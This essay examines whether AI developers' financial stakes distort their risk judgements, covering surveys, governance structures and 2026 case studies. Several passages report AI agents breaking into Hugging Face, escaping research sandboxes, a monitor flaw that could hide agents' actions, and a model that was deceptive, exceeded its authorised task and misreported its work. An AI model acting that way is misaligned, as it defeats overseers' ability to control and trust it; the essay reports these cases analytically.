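Funding ties are common elsewhere too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the survey. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design,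 but they say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

A survey team's interests can affect its results through its choice of question, even if it reports every answer honestly. AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction or something similarly bad, and half of the respondents gave 10% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study technology's effects on society, asked for a single greatest worry, and hardly anyone mentioned extinction. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But campaigners will quote the result that supports the rules they want, whether those are against superintelligence or deepfakes.

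Reputation can be as strong a stake as funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be embarrassed if someone built superintelligence and humanity survived. Rapid progress would be almost as embarrassing for scholars who have spent years calling AI overhyped. Investors want to be right about the companies they own, but a fund that has bet against AI shares gains from doubt. Professional forecasters have a better incentive, because someone will eventually score their predictions. This works for predictions about next year's benchmarks but not for predictions of extinction, because no one would be alive to score them if they came true.

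### How selection produces the same gaps

Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, of whom half put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%, and nobody changes their mind. AI companies hire 150 people from the first group and 50 from the second, perhaps because worried people are less willing to apply. The average estimate is then 6.5% among the companies' staff and 12.1% among everyone else. This gap comes entirely from who joined the companies, although someone comparing the two averages might conclude that working there nearly halves people's estimates.

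Suppose the companies also set up safety teams and hire 50 more people from the worried group. The average estimate among their staff rises to 9.2%, and the average among outsiders falls to 11.6%. Most of the gap has closed, though again nobody has changed their mind. An interviewer who spoke only to the safety teams would hear an average of 20% and conclude that company staff were much more worried than outsiders.

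Selection can therefore make company staff look complacent, alarmed or much like everyone else, and it can hide a real bias. Even if the 150 unworried employees had lowered their estimates from 4% to 2% after receiving their shares, the company's average could still look normal if it had hired enough worried people for its safety teams. People who leave because they have become worried also distort the comparison, since their high estimates then count as outsiders' estimates.

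The same process can explain differences in predicted dates. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is five years away has a strong reason to join a company building it or a group trying to stop it. Someone who thinks it is a century away will probably study something else. Both camps will therefore predict earlier dates than the average academic, even if neither money nor fear has influenced anyone. In the University College London survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to worry about existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI (5% versus 1%).

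Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate selection from bias. AI Impacts surveyed AI authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and some of them must have moved from universities to AI companies between rounds. If their estimates of the danger fell after the move, while those of similar colleagues who stayed did not, it would be more plausible that the move changed their beliefs. But they might have moved because they were already becoming more optimistic. A company could run a more reliable test by asking job applicants for their estimates, asking again two years later, and comparing those who narrowly received an offer with those who narrowly missed one.

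## Recorded decisions in which profit and caution pulled apart

Decisions are better evidence than survey answers of how people behave when caution could lose them money, as delaying a product or leaving a well-paid job can, provided that outsiders know what the alternatives were worth. For each decision here, it helps to establish who stood to gain or lose, what they would have done out of self-interest alone, what they did, and what else might explain it. A decision supports the claim that private stakes distort judgement only if people without the stake would probably have chosen differently, and it counts against the claim if people chose caution knowing that they would lose by it.

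### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him owned no part of the company, but its employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and investors also applied pressure. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The share sale went ahead early in 2024.

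Signing the letter was in many employees' financial interest, since they risked losing a chance to sell their shares. But the board had barely explained its decision, and signing was also a low-risk way to support a popular boss because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it three days after voting as a director to dismiss Altman.

Employees and investors with money at stake clearly helped to overturn Altman's dismissal, a decision made mostly by directors with no financial stake. It is much less clear that the two sides disagreed about the danger of OpenAI's technology. The law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the new directors had reason to want the matter closed.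 Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would mean the dismissal concerned both trust and safety. Three years later, people still dispute what happened, though they often describe it as financial interests prevailing over a cautious board.

### Silence as the price of vested shares

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign this agreement.

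A company that cared only about its reputation and share price would want such an agreement. Many departing employees had most of their wealth at stake, so they had a strong reason to sign. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and told them they would keep their equity.

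Taking back pay that departing staff have already earned is much harsher than offering them extra money not to criticise the company, which is common. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but whatever the intention, the agreement discouraged criticism from people who knew OpenAI well, because they had to risk a large amount of money to speak. The silence of former employees before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

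Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people had something important to say, or whether saying it would have changed a release. In July 2024, some whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. In September 2025, California passed a law protecting certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

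In 2023 Anthropic published a scaling policy, a set of rules for deciding when its models had become too dangerous to develop without better safeguards. In the policy, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, about nine months before its shares began trading, it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

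Keeping the old pledge would have cost Anthropic's owners nothing while its models were weak, but it could have cost them a great deal of money once the models were powerful. A company acting out of self-interest would be expected to drop the pledge before it became expensive, and so would a company acting out of fear of its rivals. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

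Gan's racing model supports only part of that argument. In the model, a lab that slows down alone loses some of the expected value of its stake but makes a catastrophe considerably less likely. A decision-maker who counted everyone's lives equally would think this well worth the loss. Anthropic could reply that the model leaves out any influence the company has on rivals and governments by staying at the front. Without knowing how large that influence is, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic dropped the pledge for the public's sake or its own.

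In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, although its old pledge no longer required it to. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down wants to know what Anthropic will do next month, and the old pledge, if the competitor believed it, made that easier to predict than a voluntary delay does.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also held back its largest planned training run.

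OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason for the slowdown, early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some research continued during the pause.

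Gan's model, in which a month's delay costs a lab 2.75% of its stake, gives a very rough estimate that a two-week pause might cost about 1.3%, or $13 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. That is probably too high for OpenAI's pause, because some research continued and a pause in training need not delay the finished model by as long. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, which reduced the advantage either company could gain over the other.

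A selfish company in OpenAI's position could easily have decided to pause training for two weeks, though one that thought only about beating its rivals would have kept going. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and much tougher laws.

An earlier decision may be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Before July, the company did not monitor every training run and test in which its models used tools, but concentrated on those it considered riskiest. It may have been saving money at other people's risk or have made a reasonable mistake about where the danger lay. Outsiders learned of the decision only because OpenAI described it after an attack.

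In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before restarting.

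Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's systems and found other flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told the groups it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI therefore decided for itself how long the pause should last and whether the pause had achieved enough, while losing money on every day of delay.

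### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and to do harder work with less human help. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, notes that OpenAI made the decision shortly before its developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful to the company.

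The model had tested as more deceptive than its predecessor, and it sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

If OpenAI had only wanted to make money quickly, it could have released the model with a vague warning. Customers could not have seen the internal results, though some would eventually have noticed the behaviour. People with a private stake therefore acted on bad news they could have played down.

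OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. A business will not pay much for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. And OpenAI already had a new flagship to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. A model that customers loved and only the safety staff thought dangerous would be a harder test of the company's caution.

### Staff who spoke up or left

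In July 2026, employees wrote a letter about the pace of AI development. Signing a letter may annoy an employer, but it doesn't require employees to give up shares, and an industry-wide slowdown might even suit shareholders. Resigning over the same issue before their shares vest would cost them more.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and his criticism could hurt their value because he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

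Coxon's accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure. He also thought people sometimes used excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify haste. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work genuine but inadequate. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with him about the danger and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

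Hubinger stayed and presumably kept his shares. That doesn't prove they influenced him, because he may believe he can reduce the danger more from inside. Coxon probably gave up less than an early employee would have, and he could expect well-paid work elsewhere. His resignation shows that a financial stake does not keep everyone from leaving, but more than 5,000 other employees stayed, and most of them never had to explain why.

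Days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies filed confidential paperwork for their listings in June, in the same two weeks that they released new models and warned about rapid AI progress. A company worried mainly about its share price might have kept quiet about the danger, although warnings can also be good for business.

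At Anthropic's listing on 19 November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. According to WPXI, he told CNBC that Anthropic was like a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now reach 200 with AI, and might choose 90. That is much slower than 200 but 50% faster than before, so a company can keep a promise to hold back and still go faster every year. METR had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

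That day, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build better AI without human direction. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how some safety researchers who had once supported the company had turned against it. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic answered that it was trying to make companies compete on safety. Part of the dispute predates the share sale, and neither side has identified a decision that Anthropic made differently because of the sale.

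### What companies wanted from the law

Companies also reveal some of their priorities when they try to change the laws that would bind them. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The industry's leaders later spent far more on elections.

In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections). Fortune (2025) reported that the group would counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Hinton and Bengio. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million that year, according to Gizmodo. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have also given $25 million each.

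Anthropic backed the opposite side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Amodei personally gave $1 million to an affiliated super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
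| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of the races involving Leading the Future. Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs had changed tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. According to Sledge's figures in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026),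 only 5% of the two largest networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future's donors acted roughly as one would expect from their stakes in AI. They may also sincerely believe that strict rules would slow medical progress or help China, and people who believe this are more likely to invest in AI in the first place. Anthropic donated to help elect people who might restrict it, which seems to go against its own interests, though a selfish lab could also want rules that bind its rivals, as Gan's model implies.

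A company's position on the details of a law can reveal more than whether it supports regulation in general. In 2024 California considered a bill that would have let the state sue large AI developers for failing to take precautions, even before a disaster occurred. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to enforce it before any harm occurred, and after they amended the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed it. Penalties before a disaster are the kind most likely to affect a company that could never pay for the damage, so Anthropic had sought to weaken one of the bill's most useful parts. It might have had good reasons, such as doubt that officials could tell which precautions were necessary. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a lighter California law, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices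 and report serious incidents.

OpenAI's position on an Illinois bill is easier to explain by self-interest. The bill would have shielded AI companies from liability, leaving victims to bear more of the cost of accidents. OpenAI supported it, and some employees complained. The company then dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Many of those employees presumably owned shares, so people with a financial stake were arguing for stricter rules. OpenAI may also have realised that the harm to its reputation from supporting the shield outweighed the benefit.

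The employees had complained about Leading the Future too. OpenAI replied in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never given money to a super PAC and that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. But a month earlier Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied giving or receiving such funding. The non-profit does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check the claim from public records.

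OpenAI's statement also condemned astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had been running anonymous accounts on the social network X. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that in September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future's network. The donations had become a greater political liability by then, so his withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind about regulation.

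### A gamble without shareholders

Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, is a useful comparison because the scientists who carried it out on 16 July 1945 had no ownership stake in the bomb. Even DuPont, which built the plant that made the bomb's plutonium, worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy life on Earth. Hans Bethe and others calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in 1959 that the scientists had agreed to stop if the chance was greater than about three in a million. Nobody asked permission of the 2.3 billion people then alive, for whom a chance of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

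The figure may be unreliable. Compton gave it 14 years after the test, and Bethe later insisted that the reaction was impossible. If the others were equally sure, they did not knowingly risk destroying the world. But in a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues, who also judged such a disaster very unlikely, still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. So some of the scientists seem to have accepted a small remaining doubt.

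The Manhattan Project scientists had other private stakes, such as their reputations and the wish to see years of work succeed. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany no longer had a serious bomb programme. Nearly everyone else was still working in July 1945, when Germany had surrendered but the war with Japan continued. If fear of a German bomb had been their only motive, more of them would probably have left too.

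People can take such gambles without expecting to profit, so removing the shares from AI companies might not stop them. But profit may still make a difference. Amodei's lowest estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is more than 30,000 times Compton's figure of three in a million. Profit is one possible reason for that gap, as are rivalry and the hope of larger benefits. Amodei's figure also covers the whole industry, while Compton's covered a single test.

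People who own no shares can also make bad estimates, so a search for financial motives can miss serious mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to produce an explosion of about six megatons. It produced 15 because they had misunderstood how one of the bomb's ingredients would behave. Fallout injured people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

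### How the cases divide

| Decision | Bearing on the distortion claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | For | People risked losing their wealth by criticising the company |
| OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield | For, weakly | The company would have gained at victims' expense, but it changed its position |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | Against | OpenAI acted on bad results that outsiders could not see |
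| Coxon's resignation | Against, for one person | He gave up shares and criticised a company whose shares he still owned |
| OpenAI's support for SB 315 | Against, weakly | Employees pressed for stricter rules, but the company's reputation was also at risk |
| Altman's removal and return | Either | Loyalty and the share sale both favoured his return |
| Anthropic's withdrawn pledge | Either | Rivalry and private gain predicted the same choice |
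| The training pauses | Either | Further break-ins would have been expensive too |
| The July letter and the dispute over Anthropic's listing | Either | Neither identifies a decision that would have been different without the stake |
| Campaign spending on both sides | Either | Sincere beliefs and financial interests mostly coincided |

The exit agreements are the clearest evidence of distortion, but they concern what people could say rather than how anyone judged a danger. None of these cases clearly shows an executive underestimating a risk because of a private stake. Such errors may be rare, or they may go undetected because no document would distinguish a sincere mistake of this kind from any other.

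Counting the rows would be misleading, because journalists report scandals and companies announce their own restraint, but neither publicizes ordinary decisions. Suppose a company makes 200 decisions a year about which tests to run, how long to spend on them, and what counts as a pass. If private stakes swayed one in ten, 20 decisions would be distorted, and the public might never hear of any of them. Most of the cases also come from two companies, which compete with each other, hire each other's staff and respond to the same incidents.

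## Independent checks and how well they work

If private stakes sway decisions that the public never hears about, exposing bad decisions afterwards will do little good. The alternatives are to change the stakes beforehand or to have someone else decide. AI companies have tried versions of both, and economists working with factories in India have properly tested one way of having someone else decide.

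### What each remedy can reach

In the earlier example, an owner who stood to gain nine times what she had would accept a 90% risk of death, while a bystander whose life would improve by 10% would accept about 9%. A cap that let her no more than double her wealth would lower her threshold to 50%, and a sharing scheme that doubled the value of the bystander's life would raise his to 50%. With both measures together, they would agree about every launch. But at a 30% risk she would still launch, as she would have before, and he would now approve because sharing had made the gamble worthwhile for him, even though it was no safer.

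Neither scheme helps much if the owner thinks the danger is 1% when it is really 30%. Making her sell her shares might improve her judgement, but she would still want her life's work to succeed, and the law students in Spamann's experiment were biased towards their side even with no money at stake. Disclosure mainly addresses reporting effects, and in the coin-jar experiment it left the people it was meant to protect worse off.

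Giving the decision to an outsider who shares the losses but not the profits could in principle address all four effects. She has no private reason to accept a high risk, has not spent years persuading investors that the product is safe, can ask for the tests that the company left out, and need not be an enthusiast for the technology. In practice, much depends on who appoints and pays her, what information she can see, and whether she can stop a launch. She is a binding check if she can stop or change a decision against the wishes of those who profit from it, and otherwise an adviser.

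### Caps and promises to share

OpenAI's old profit cap was meant to limit investors' financial stake in the company. An early investor whose $10 million had grown to $200 million was still far below the limit of 100 times her investment, so she gained as much from each further rise in OpenAI's value as an uncapped investor would. The cap therefore gave her no reason to be careful about ordinary products. OpenAI later abolished it, which suggests that a cap lasts only while the owners are willing to keep it.

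In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed a binding promise to share extreme profits. An AI company would sign it early, while such profits still seemed unlikely and the promise was therefore cheap. The payment would depend on the company's yearly profit as a share of the world's total output, with rates that rise in steps like those of an income tax. In their illustration, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. For a profit P between 1% and 10% of world output W, the payment is

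0.01 × 0.009W + 0.2 × (P − 0.01W)

World output last year was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A company with an annual profit of $100 billion would pay nothing. A company whose profit was 5% of world output, or $5.9 trillion, would pay about $11 billion at the 1% rate and $944 billion at the 20% rate. The total of $955 billion would be the largest act of charity in history, but the company would still keep 84% of its profit.

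The clause would therefore do little to slow a race. In Gan's model, a lab agrees to delay by a month only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by about 8.3%. That threshold would fall to 7.6% if the clause took 16% of the winner's prize, and would still be 5.75% if it took half, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Losing would also remain nearly as bad for the other labs, because the money goes to the world at large and not to them, and no formula can share out the prestige of being first.

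Anthropic has a milder arrangement, a public benefit fund that holds about 5% of the company. According to Mint, the board can add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by another 50%, but the directors will decide each time whether to do so.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who choose caution, because shareholders would find it harder to sue them for sacrificing profit, but it doesn't require directors to be cautious. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that the status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue if directors neglected the mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges the same gap, and the company created the trust in 2023 to fill it.

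Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has room for five trustees, who own no shares in the company and choose four of its seven directors. Legally, it is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

TIME reported that Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This takes the choice away from the executives, but a group that selects its own members may keep the outlook it started with. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the whole arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

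In October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four are eminent and have little obvious need for Anthropic's approval. But none of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. If they have to decide whether a new model is too dangerous, they will probably rely on explanations from other people, including Anthropic's own staff.

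The trustees also have no direct power over a launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and can only elect and remove the directors who might do so. They are entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could materially change the company or its business. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

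A vacancy can also weaken the trust's control. In early October, loops reports, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, ordinary shareholders had chosen Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors had chosen the sixth. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie, so his side would have won if the trust's three directors had voted against the other three.

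The rule against a financial interest applies to the trustees, but companies commonly pay directors partly in shares, so a director whom the trust chose may still gain from a launch. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that two such directors, the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The company used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, one of the founders the trust was meant to restrain.

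### The founders' vote

Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus gave the founders no special share. The company added one in a later draft, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share carries 50.1% of general votes, and new stock can't dilute that portion. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of them can decide an ordinary matter, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. If they can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

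A founder can give away 98% of his shares and keep his voting power. This preserves his control but separates it from money. If the founders carry out their pledges, the people casting the deciding votes will have much less wealth at stake. The separation may be incomplete, because Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

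The founders' control also protects them from impatient investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the prospectus, this control could make an unwanted takeover more difficult, as well as any attempt by shareholders to remove directors. This protection helps only if the founders are more cautious than the investors. They could then refuse, for example, a pension fund that wanted a dangerous model on sale sooner.

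NPR reports that the trust itself can also be removed if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a scenario in which the trustees want to hold a model back for a few months of extra tests, and founders and employees, who own much of the company, join forces to neutralise them. One dissenting founder could prevent the removal, which is a real safeguard, and a shareholder vote would at least make the dispute public. But the seven people who must agree have the largest private stakes in the company. The trust agreement was also not public in October, so outsiders could not check its exact terms.

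There is no publicly known case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management over a launch. It may never have needed to, or it may be reluctant to use its power because doing so could lead to its removal.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more power on paper than Anthropic's trust, because it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker explains. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have an explicit right to do this.

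That makes the committee a legally binding check. An internal group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee overrules it. OpenAI said in 2024 that the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, so the people it may have to overrule also supply much of its evidence.

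The boards of OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company overlap, with two exceptions. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

Christiano's career also shows how few people do this work. He once worked at OpenAI, was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and left the trust before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute. METR, the non-profit that has since examined both companies, began as a project at a research centre he founded. None of this is improper, and he has expertise that Anthropic's current trustees lack. But when the same few people check one organisation after another, they may share blind spots and be reluctant to offend colleagues they will need later.

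The attorney general is a more independent check, with no shares or career in the industry, and the agreement gives the attorney general a reason to ask questions if OpenAI weakens the committee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mostly have handed out grants. But she warned that it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to disclose much.

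Legal power alone may not be enough. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay. Employees might also threaten to leave if a committee halted a popular and profitable release.

### Companies with one person in charge

Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes in SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority in Meta. Both companies have outside directors, some of whom may be independent-minded, but each founder can outvote all other shareholders in electing directors. The founder could also replace the members of any safety committee. Critics can go to court, and Legal 500 reports that in late October 2026 shareholders challenged a change to Meta's shares that would preserve Zuckerberg's control. Such cases concern fairness to other shareholders, not whether a model is safe.

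A founder in this position can also be more careful than an ordinary chief executive, because no investor can dismiss him for delaying a product. The company will slow down if he sees the danger clearly and cares about it, but if he has talked himself into thinking the danger is small, nobody inside can correct the mistake. Anthropic's structure is a little safer in this respect because at least four founders would have to make the same mistake.

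### Outsiders with access

An outsider can check a company's evidence without formal power over the company. From August to October 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with staff.

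METR concluded that AI was responsible for most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but someone who had only interviewed staff would have formed a very different impression from someone who had also seen the scores.

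Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies and relies on donations. The companies do give it free access to their models, which it needs for its research. A company could therefore still punish an unwelcome report by refusing METR access in future. The report gives no sign that this made METR timid. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team therefore at least did not find only what it was looking for.

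However, readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish said, explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This reason may be sincere, but it also suits Anthropic. Publication slows the race in Gan's model when every lab does it, but a lab that was alone in publishing its secrets would only help its rivals. A second independent team could examine the redacted evidence without publishing it and tell the public whether METR's judgement was sound.

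METR could not stop anything either. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought the findings, read alongside Anthropic's safety policy, showed that the company had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Later that month, it announced a delay to its next model, but there is no public evidence that METR's report was the reason.

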